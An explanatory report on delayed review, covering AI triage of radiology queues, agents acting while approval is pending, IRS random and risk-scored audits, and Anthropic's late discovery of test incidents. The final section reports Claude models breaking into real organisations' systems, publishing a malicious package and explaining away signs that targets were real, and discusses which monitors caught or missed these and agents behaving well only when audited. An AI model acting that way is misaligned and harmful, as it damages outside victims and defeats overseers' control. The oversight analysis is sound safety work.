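Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates this software, built a more detailed model. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculated the average wait for patients who have the disease as

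share of their scans that the AI flags × wait if flagged + share that it misses × wait if not flagged

The model can also include emergency scans that go ahead of all others, a second radiologist, and longer reading times when the patient is ill. In the model, a radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, so flagged scans wait even less than in the example above.

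In one of the paper's examples, a single radiologist takes ten minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time. One patient in ten has the disease, and the AI catches 95% of those cases while wrongly flagging about 12% of the others. Unsorted scans wait 40 minutes on average. With AI sorting, the radiologist reaches diseased scans about 36 minutes sooner on average. By the same formulas, the one diseased scan in twenty that the AI misses waits about 50 minutes, ten minutes longer than without sorting. Elsewhere the paper puts the average saving for diseased scans at about an hour, which is longer than the unsorted wait.

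A more sensitive setting can save less time, because the AI flags more scans and more false alarms join the front of the queue. If it flags every scan, sorting saves no time. Sorting also helps little in a quiet department, because at 30% load the unsorted wait is only about four minutes.

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared the model with real records from the University of Chicago. They used 11,252 chest scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Of these, 4,694 were from before the hospital introduced the AI, and the AI checked the other 6,558. The table gives the average time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who had a clot.

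| | Before AI | With AI | Saving | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 69 minutes | 47 minutes | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 45 minutes | 42 minutes | 3 minutes (not significant) | 2 minutes |

This pattern is consistent with the study's averages, which imply that the three radiologists on duty were busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% at other times.

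The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers could not measure how many radiologists were available. The department usually had three or four. The predicted saving of 30 minutes assumes three, and with four it falls to almost nothing. The researchers also had to discard nearly a third of the scans because their recorded times showed the report finished before the scan. Still, the difference between busy and quiet hours is hard to explain if the AI had no effect.

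The model can explain why earlier studies disagreed. Thompson and colleagues list results for lung clots that range from no significant change to a reduction of 12 minutes. One hospital cut the median time to report clots on scans ordered for other reasons from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. Nobody had suspected clots in these patients, so their scans were in the slow routine queue, where sorting can help most. But another hospital found no significant change for the same kind of scan.

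### Whether patients get a diagnosis sooner

A faster report only helps if something happens sooner as a result. The strongest test is the LungIMPACT trial, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran in five UK hospital groups and reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. AI analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. On randomly chosen days, it also moved abnormal X-rays up the reading list.

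| Median time from X-ray | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Sorting the reading list saved 13 hours, just over 1% of the 46 days that patients typically waited for a diagnosis. It shortened only the first part of that wait, and most of the delay came later, particularly from a shortage of CT appointments.

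An earlier study by some of the same researchers changed the later steps too. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

In LungIMPACT, patients who turned out to have lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 38 days if both the radiologist and the AI had called the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days if both had called it normal. Some of the cancers in the second group were probably invisible on the X-ray, so better reading could not have prevented the whole delay. But the gap is so large that finding a few more cancers could matter more than reading every X-ray a few hours sooner.

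Studies of emergencies have produced mixed results. A Yale University team found no improvement in report times or length of stay for patients with lung clots, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). In *CATalyze-AI*, a 2026 study of 265 stroke patients, AI did not significantly change the time from arrival to the request for a transfer to a specialist hospital, although the time from brain scan to request fell by about 7 minutes. The time from arrival to treatment fell by 31 minutes. Most of that reduction came after the transfer request, so the AI's faster reading of the scan cannot directly explain most of it.

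Some hospitals report much larger gains, but they usually changed more than the order in which scans were read. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), the average time to finish a report fell from 876 minutes to 82. The AI also drafted the reports, and the time for normal X-rays fell by 89%, almost as much as for critical ones. Sorting alone can't produce large gains for both, because it speeds up some scans by delaying others. Nearly all of the gain must have come from writing reports faster, and perhaps from radiologists having seen the same X-rays before.

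The same check is useful for a Korean study of brain bleeds, *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025). Report times fell by about 40% for scans with a bleed, but by slightly more for scans without one, so something else must have sped up the department. Better evidence of the AI's effect is that scans with a bleed moved from about seventh in the day's reading order to first or second. Another before-and-after study, *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026), found that reports came 27 minutes sooner overall. Radiologists also assessed actual bleeds sooner, but that improvement was not statistically significant. Some of the researchers work for the AI's maker.

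The way an alert reaches the radiologist also matters. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a study in Alabama in which reports on brain bleeds took longer with AI. Diagnostic Imaging, in an article on what appears to be the same study, notes that the AI's alerts appeared in a separate window and not in the reading list. A radiologist working through the list in order would have had to notice the window to benefit from the alert.

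### Agents that carry on while they wait

While a scan waits in a hospital queue, the disease progresses, but the queue triggers no further actions. An AI agent may take many more steps while it waits for a person to review one. If the person rejects that step, some of the later ones may depend on it.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and an email asks it to change one supplier's bank account number. The request could be genuine or a common type of fraud. The agent makes the change, asks a person to check it, and keeps working. The person rejects the change 55 minutes later, but by then the agent has sent four payments to the new account and told the supplier that its invoices are settled. The company can easily restore the old account number, but it may not be able to recover the money.

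An agent that *pauses* would have made no payments in those 55 minutes, so the refusal would have been fully effective. But if the request was genuine, the supplier would have waited unnecessarily.

An agent that continues *only with reversible steps* could have drafted the four payments, then sent them at once if the person approved or deleted them if the person refused. It could also have safely paid other suppliers, since those payments did not depend on the disputed account number. This extends the proposal in *AI Agents Under EU Law* to suspend only the steps that depend on a held action.

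An agent that continues *freely* loses no time, but a refusal may come too late to prevent anything.

To compare these, suppose an agent asks permission for 100 actions, each answer takes an hour, and the reviewer refuses five. Assume half of the agent's work is reversible or unrelated to the action under review. Undoing the results of a refused action takes an hour if the agent took only reversible steps and four hours if it continued freely.

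| While the answer is pending | Waiting time | Time spent undoing work | Cases with possible permanent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 100 hours | 0 hours | 0 |
| Continue only with reversible steps | 50 hours | 5 hours | 0 |
| Continue freely | 0 hours | 20 hours | 5 |

Continuing freely saves 50 hours of waiting compared with taking only reversible steps, but adds 15 hours of repairs. If an hour of waiting is as bad as an hour of repairs, continuing freely is worthwhile only if the permanent harm from a refused action is, on average, equivalent to less than seven hours of work. The real threshold is probably lower, because an agent can often work on another task while it waits, whereas repairs usually take up a person's time.

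The middle option depends on knowing which steps are reversible. A company can correct a wrong price on its website in seconds, but not the purchases that customers have already made. Agents that deal with other organisations make this harder. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that failures can arise between organisations' agents where no single organisation's controls reach. If another company's agent has acted on a message, withdrawing the message does not undo the action. A cautious rule would treat anything that leaves the organisation as irreversible.

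A refusal also needs a way to take effect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which connects the decision to something that can stop the action. The alerts at Target were advisory in this sense.

Jarmak also describes a safeguard for when one agent takes over a task from another that doesn't know it has been replaced. Each agent's permission carries a number, which changes when the task is reassigned. The system the agents write to, such as a database, then rejects any change that carries the old number. A company could use the same method for refusals. Once a person says no, the payment system would reject further payments under the old permission, even from an agent that had not yet received the answer.

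Whether agents pause while they wait also affects how long reviewers take to answer. Reid and colleagues say one risk of systems with many agents is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. Pausing limits this, because an agent that is waiting for an answer can't ask another question about the same task. If 20 agents each work on one task, at most 20 questions can be pending, and a reviewer who answers 10 an hour can clear them in two hours. If the agents carry on instead and send the same reviewer 12 questions an hour, the backlog grows by two every hour. Each refusal then takes longer to arrive than the last, and more steps depend on the disputed action by the time it does.

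Some of an agent's questions will go unanswered, as many security alerts do. If the agent pauses for an answer, the task stays unfinished and someone will eventually ask why. If it carries on, the task looks complete and the unanswered question is easy to overlook.

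## Tax audits chosen by risk score and at random

A tax authority plans to examine only a small share of its cases, whereas security teams leave alerts unexamined because they run out of time. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 0.5% of the roughly 148 million individual tax returns for 2014. It selected nearly all of the audited returns using scores, rules or an examiner's judgment. It also audited a small random sample, including many people it had no reason to suspect, to find out what its usual methods miss.

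### How the IRS chooses returns

The best-known IRS risk score is the Discriminant Function (DIF). This statistical model estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed by a significant amount (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). A high score makes an audit more likely.

Most newer AI systems also pre-screen cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 43 IRS projects on tax compliance and fraud in June 2025, 18 of them in operation. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI usually gives a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to pursue the case.

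The IRS selects some returns for audit without human involvement. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that the IRS pays through the tax system. In 2014, an automated programme selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*). About two-thirds of EITC audits took place before the IRS paid the refund. If one of these audits is a false alarm, the household has to wait for money it is owed. An audit after the refund does not delay the payment, and the IRS then tries to recover any excess.

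The random sample comes from the National Research Program (NRP), which accounted for about 2% of audited returns in 2014. The NRP sorts taxpayers into groups by income and other characteristics, draws returns at random from each group, and weights the results to represent the whole population. Its examiners check a return almost line by line, while ordinary audits focus on a few issues.

### Missing labels for unflagged returns

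Suppose a score flags 1,000 of 100,000 returns, and auditors find that 600 of the flagged returns are wrong. They can't tell from this whether the score is good, because nobody has checked how many of the other 99,000 returns are wrong.

| Wrong returns among the 99,000 | Number missed | Share of all wrong returns caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 495 | 55% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 11% |

The audit records are identical in both rows. An audit labels a return "correct" or "incorrect", and the returns without labels are the ones with low risk scores. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

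Retraining can make the problem permanent. If the developers treat every unflagged return as correct, the model learns to classify the evasion it missed as honest reporting. If they leave those returns out, the model has to extrapolate from returns that looked different. Either way, a new form of evasion that starts with a low score keeps it, because no audit supplies an example of that evasion.

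The IRS avoids this with DIF by training it only on the random audits, leaving out the far more numerous ordinary ones. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog for the IRS, examined several of the agency's newer models, which instead learn from current returns, without any past audit results, and look for combinations of entries that seem out of place.

A model that learns what is normal from the tax returns themselves can detect evasion that no auditor has seen before, but an unusual return is not necessarily wrong. The model may also miss errors that most people make. For example, GAO estimates that about 65% of people who reported income from their own unincorporated business in 2014 and 2015 understated it.

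TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommends using audit results to monitor and refine these models. This is sensible, provided the results include random audits. Using only ordinary audits would introduce the selective labels problem into models that did not have it. TIGTA also found that the IRS had no process for checking whether its AI models chose better cases than the methods they replaced.

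### What a random sample can show

If a share *p* of unflagged cases is bad, the probability that *n* random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5% of unflagged cases are bad, 200 random checks have a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 checks.

Finding one wrong return among those the score didn't flag proves that the score misses some, but measuring how many it misses is harder. Suppose auditors check 600 of the 99,000 unflagged returns in the example and find three wrong ones. The best estimate is that 0.5% of unflagged returns are wrong, but with so few errors found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%. This means the score could be catching anywhere from 29% to 85% of all wrong returns.

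If 300 random checks find no bad cases, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of all cases are bad, because at a rate of 1% there would still be a 5% chance of finding none. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean checks support an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so showing that fewer than one case in 10,000 is bad takes about 30,000 clean checks.

These limits depend on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of cases. Three hundred clean checks support the same conclusion whether there are 10,000 cases or ten million, which makes sampling attractive for systems that handle very large numbers of cases.

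Sampling works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose that 0.5% of an AI agent's actions waste $100 each, while one in 100,000 does $1 million of damage. The common fault costs an average of 50 cents per action and the rare one $10, so the rare fault is 20 times as expensive. A random sample of 300 actions would probably contain one or two of the common faults but has only a 0.3% chance of containing the rare one. Requiring prior approval for the kinds of action that could do such damage protects better against it.

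### Combining random and targeted audits

Random audits take staff time away from more suspicious returns and burden honest people. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether a single selection method could both recover tax and measure evasion.

The simulation used NRP audits of returns from 2006 to 2014. Examiners had audited every return in this pool, so the researchers knew what each choice would have found. Each method selected 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. All the methods started with two years of random selection because audit results take time to arrive.

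| Selection method | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated evasion | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted evasion | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted, with some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

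Henderson and colleagues propose a weighted lottery. It sorts returns into bands by predicted evasion and gives the riskier bands a higher chance of selection, but leaves every return some chance. The estimate then corrects for the unequal odds. A return that had a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten returns, and one with a one in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000.

The lottery, which kept some randomness, recovered about 5% less than always choosing the highest predictions, a difference within the margin of error. The correction made the lottery's estimate right on average, but a single return rated low-risk that turned out to be badly wrong could change it a lot. Counting both average error and spread, the estimate was typically about 31% off, compared with about 10% for the method that picked mostly by prediction and partly at random.

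Henderson and colleagues still prefer the lottery for public policy because it is accurate on average even when the model is wrong. The other method used its model to estimate the results of unaudited returns. The researchers could measure that model's error only because they had a full set of random audits to compare it with. An agency that had given up random audits wouldn't have that set.

The simulation gives weaker support to the fear that a model retrained on the audits it chose will stop finding evasion. The method that always selected the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most tax throughout. But it began with two years of random audits, and its predictions were noisy enough that it kept selecting some ordinary returns by mistake. Henderson and colleagues warn that these mistakes may not provide enough variety in a larger population.

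### A score that looked for the wrong errors

Random audits can also show that a score works as designed but was designed for the wrong goal. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it does not know taxpayers' race. They estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, and tested the method against North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. They give a range because their two ways of using these estimates err in opposite directions.

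Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the EITC. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. Ordinary audit records cover only people the IRS had already chosen, so researchers could not use them to explain this difference. Elzayn and colleagues instead used 71,878 random audits to simulate the results of other selection rules.

The main EITC audit programme looked for people who had claimed too much credit. When the researchers simulated a selection rule with that aim, it selected Black claimants more often than others. When they designed the rule to find the most unpaid tax of any kind, it selected Black claimants less often than others. The claimants who owed the most were disproportionately not Black. They had typically hidden substantial business income, which also made them appear poor enough for the credit, and a score based only on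 excess credits left out most of what they owed.

Changing the aim would recover more tax per audit, but each audit would cost more, because checking business income takes more work than checking whether a child lives with the claimant. The extra cost may be worthwhile. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) found that an additional dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

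The IRS has since acknowledged the disparity, audited fewer EITC returns, and begun testing two new models for selecting which ones to audit. It had no results to report when government auditors reviewed these changes in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*.

### A shrinking sample

The random sample that made these studies possible has become much smaller, as GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) records.

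| Tax year | Approximate number of NRP audits |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2018 | 4,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS attributes the reduction to declining resources. It now uses AI to choose the sample. Of the 4,000 returns for 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 in a way that gave every return some chance of selection, and AI helped sort returns into groups that might reveal new kinds of error. The other 2,500 were returns that the AI predicted would produce a large change in tax. Because these resemble targeted audits, the 1,500 are best suited to revealing errors the AI misses.

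The margin of error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so going from 14,200 random audits to 1,500 makes it about three times as wide. The margin is wider still for particular groups. The NRP once included over 2,500 EITC returns a year and now includes fewer than 500. If a quarter of EITC returns contain an error, a simple random sample of 2,500 would estimate that share to within 1.7 percentage points, and a sample of 500 to within 3.8. Federal guidelines from 2018 called for a margin of 3 points or less on estimates of improper payments, although later guidelines are more flexible.

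The IRS dropped its traditional sampling method after the 2019 tax year, before it had evaluated the new one. By August 2025 it had documented most of how the AI models work, but GAO still listed the evaluation plan as incomplete, and work on a process for validating the models was on hold. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still listed the recommendation to evaluate the models that select high-income returns as open in June.

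Staff cuts in 2025 make this harder to fix. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits will leave less data to train new models or update old ones, particularly when a change in tax law alters how people behave. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson adds that the latest projections of unpaid tax still rely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that the update due in autumn 2025 is late.

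The accuracy of even a large random sample depends on the examiners. Examiners in the IRS's National Research Program found individual underreporting worth $145 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, but the IRS estimated the true figure at $278 billion. It compared examiners who had audited similar returns and estimated what the best of them would have found on every return. This estimate still omits errors that all examiners miss, and it can be too high if examiners allege errors that don't exist.

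Examiners' misses also make random checks less likely to find a bad case. If 0.5% of cases are bad and the reviewer recognises only half of the bad ones, 200 random checks have a 39% chance of finding at least one, compared with 63% if the reviewer recognised them all.

### How often to audit if the aim is deterrence

Audits can also prevent violations by people who expect them. Suppose that cheating gains someone *g* if nobody notices and costs them *P* if an audit catches them. With an audit rate of *a*, the expected result of cheating is

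(1 − a) × g − a × P

The expected payoff from cheating is negative when the audit rate *a* exceeds g/(g + P). If the gain g is 1 and the loss P is 9, the rate has to exceed 10%, assuming that audits detect every violation. If they detect only half, the rate has to exceed 20%.

At the IRS's overall audit rate of about 0.5%, the loss from being caught would have to be nearly 200 times the gain from cheating for audits alone to deter it. Yet most people pay most of what they owe, partly because audits are not the only check. Employers report wages to the IRS, which can compare them with what workers declare. According to GAO, people misreport about 1% of income when others report it this way, but about 55% when others report little or none of it. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of work involved, but a simple check of every return against an independent record probably deters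 more cheating than a rare, thorough audit.

The formula also explains why a tax authority might keep its risk scores secret. Deterrence depends on the audit rate a cheat expects, and someone who knows how to stay below the threshold of a purely targeted system expects a rate of zero. Random audits raise that expected rate, but they deter cheating only if they are frequent enough. The NRP audits 4,000 of some 150 million returns, or about one in 37,000, so it serves to measure cheating and can hardly deter it by itself.

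*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that people generally reported their taxes much more accurately after a face-to-face audit, but that audits by mail sometimes made later compliance worse. One possible reason is that people who get through a superficial audit learn how little auditors check.

### Audits of Indonesian village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested whether the threat of an audit deters corruption. He ran a field experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that their project was certain to be audited.

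To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. In villages without the guaranteed audit, about 28% of the spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

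The experiment assigned audits to villages at random, so it is strong evidence that expecting an audit changes behaviour. Under the simple formula, a 100% audit rate with any penalty at all should have stopped the theft, but about 70% of it continued. Auditors mostly found faults in paperwork, which seldom led to punishment, so officials could be certain of an audit and still avoid a penalty. Officials in the audited villages also hired more of their relatives, which suggests that some of the corruption shifted to a form that the audits were less likely to punish.

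### Whether an audit can deter an AI system

Audits can deter an AI system only if it anticipates that someone may check its actions and the prospect of a penalty changes what it does. A spam filter meets neither condition, so auditing it more often reveals more of its errors but does not deter them. An AI agent may be able to reason about audits, but it has no money to lose, and a threat to retrain it or shut it down matters only if its training has made it act to avoid those outcomes.

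Penalties can shape a system more directly during training. If developers audit a random share of an agent's actions and give a reward of −*P* for each violation they find, and each unnoticed violation earns *g*, violations lower the average reward once the audit rate exceeds *g*/(*g* + *P*). The formula is the same as before, but the agent doesn't need to foresee the penalty, because training adjusts its behaviour afterwards. However, if audited tasks look different from others, training can produce an agent that behaves well only when it detects signs of an audit.

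If reviewers draw the sample after the agent has acted, the agent can't learn from the task whether its work will be checked. This protects the sample as a measure of the agent's behavior, even if the agent is indifferent to penalties, but it doesn't make deterrence dependable. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not persist, and a tendency to behave well under threat of audit could be one such property.

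Deterrence may work better on the people around the system. A company that faces fines for its agents' violations has a reason to supervise them, much as the village officials had a reason to watch their spending. But an anonymous attacker who plants instructions for an agent to read is harder to deter because they have little to lose.

### Random checks and planted errors

For an AI agent with an automated monitor, random checks of the actions the monitor did not flag would serve the same purpose as the NRP. But simple random samples contain few bad cases. Jarmak's guidance on testing AI graders gives the example of a workload in which 95% of items are routine, 3% are borderline and 2% are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests testing an equal number of each kind, such as 40,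 and then reweighting the results to match the real workload.

Planting errors is one way to get 40 defects without waiting for them to occur. Airport security has long done this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) recommend the same for people who oversee AI agents, and Anthropic used planted commands in its trial.

Random checks estimate how often an agent's actions are bad, planted errors estimate how often reviewers catch bad actions, and the two are more informative together. Suppose reviewers check unflagged actions at random and judge 0.5% of them to be bad. If the same reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is about 75%, and the true share of bad actions is probably closer to 0.67%. IRS officials told GAO that the agency can't audit the same taxpayer twice, so it has to estimate indirectly what its examiners miss.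 An organisation that reviews an agent's logs can show the same record to several reviewers or plant a known error.

Planted errors test only for problems that someone thought of, so a reviewer may score well on them and still miss a new kind of failure. They should vary and look like ordinary work, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests instead of real problems. When reviewers approve actions before they run, the program must block planted actions even if the reviewer allows them. Reviewers should find out that an item was a test only after answering, since they may respond differently if they suspect a drill.

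## AI test transcripts reviewed months later

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic checked its models' behaviour in security tests mainly by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, though it monitored some high-risk tests live, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test. In July, the company searched a much larger set of transcripts and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

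### Three incidents found in a day

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. The model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but the test environment, supplied by an outside company, Irregular, was online by mistake. Neither company knew. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests measure what the underlying model can do.

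On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its security tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It sent notices to Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

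The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so most of the delay came before anyone searched the transcripts. Even if Anthropic had completed the search and notified every organisation on 23 July, they would have learned of the intrusions only four days sooner. Anthropic began the search because of a competitor's announcement, without which the delay could have been much longer.

### The batch that the first search missed

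The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. To find them quickly, the company used AI agents, which missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found this batch in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was due to investigate the incidents independently. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed this incident in an assessment on 9 September.

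This was a failure of pre-screening. Nobody had misjudged the January transcript, because the search had never put it in front of a reviewer.

| Incident | Happened in 2026 | Found by Anthropic | Delay before discovery | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 enters an outside organisation's system | January | August | 6 to 8 months | 9 September |
| Earliest of the three incidents found in July | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | 30 July |
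| False tip to Philadelphia police (described below) | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 9 October |

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

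The search caught all four known incidents, which worked like planted errors. But that result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 47%, and the staff who designed the search already knew what these incidents looked like. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

Random sampling was unlikely to reveal the three incidents that Anthropic found in July, because they involved only six runs, or about one in every 23,500. A sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. Raising that chance to 95% would have taken about 55,000 runs, and even that sample would have had only about a 13% chance of covering all three incidents. Sampling makes sense when a person has to read each record, but software can scan them all.

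### Notifying victims and correcting the tests

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July could begin repairs only because they had learned of the intrusions through the review. By 9 September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

The company also asked outside testers to verify before each test that the environment is sealed and the exercise can be solved, and to tell the model explicitly what is off limits. It added tests that resemble the incidents to its pre-release checks. Its earlier checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

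### A revised explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. Claude often called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and the company concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

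It changed its view after experimenting with the transcripts. The incident that worried it most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python registry. In the original run, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly identified signs of the real internet. Researchers then showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. The model could recognise the evidence, but during the task it mostly explained it away or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

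Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and to recklessness, the models' willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It still found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise.

In one of the July cases, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. Anthropic had taken this as tentative evidence that newer models respond better, but the experiments weakened that conclusion. When researchers reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack. A transcript records a single outcome, so someone who only reads it cannot tell whether that outcome was typical.

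The January incident doesn't fit the July explanation either. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, that model never reasoned that it was in a simulation. It treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and considered that they might belong to an unrelated party in only 1%. It also repeatedly tried to abandon the task, which is one reason Anthropic is less concerned about this case.

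The new explanation is better supported than the first, but it is still uncertain because edited transcripts cannot perfectly recreate the original tests, AI models graded many of the results, and Anthropic was assessing its own products. METR's investigation should help with the last problem. Its agreement gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. Publishing early was still reasonable, because the victims needed to know about the intrusions in July and could do without a good account of the models' reasoning until September. But Anthropic made a mistake by including a confident explanation of that reasoning in the early report.

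### What the review came too late to prevent

By the time anyone read the transcripts, the models had taken login details and user data, deleted records in one case, and read one person's private information in another. An organisation can still change a password months later, but it can't reverse a privacy breach. In the delay model from the first section, F(L) had reached 1 for this part of the harm long before the review began.

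A check during the tests could have prevented much of it, because the attacks were slow. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 had settled on publishing the package by about action 70 of 1,881, but it did not succeed until about action 1,400. If it worked at a steady pace, that left at least seven hours to stop it, so a person who answered an alert within an hour or two would have been in time.

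The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's automated systems removed it. By then 15 systems had installed it, all probably run by security companies that examine new packages. PyPI's check therefore limited the damage long before Anthropic knew about it.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that the timing of a warning also matters. Researchers returned to points in the Mythos 5 transcript near harmful actions and inserted a reminder of what was off limits. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier, and never without a reminder. A warning at the start of a long task may therefore be much less effective than the same warning just before a harmful action.

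Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to hide evidence in any of the four incidents, so the late reviewers at least had reliable records. AI control researchers study how to use AI models safely even if the models might be working against their developers. They plan for a model that may choose when to act against its developers, which limits the value of any review that follows an irreversible act.

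### Blocking first and alerting a person second

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had added a classifier to its internal security tests. The classifier watches for a model that aggressively probes or tries to leave its test environment, or that unexpectedly gains internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Under asynchronous escalation, the model can keep acting until someone reads the alert. Here the task has already ended, so the person can investigate the next morning without further harm from that run. This arrangement is also stricter than Claude Code's approval classifier, which normally lets the agent look for another approach after a refusal.

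Ending the task suits tests because a false alarm mainly wastes time and computing, and staff can run the test again.

Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for the classifier, but it did check whether various monitors would have caught the three July incidents. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. Claude Code's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents. New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would also have caught two, but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which concerned Anthropic most. These results probably overstate how well the new monitors work, because their developers already knew about the incidents.

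Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic built a similar classifier for its higher-risk training environments and paused training in them for several weeks. Anthropic modified this version so that training would not reward a model for evading it. This problem does not arise in tests, because their results do not change the model.

A person still has to judge the alert correctly. Anthropic's automated monitors also look for flawed training environments, such as ones a model can pass by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. With the new test classifier, a reviewer who makes the same mistake cannot undo the block on the original action, but might let the next test run with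 the problem unfixed.

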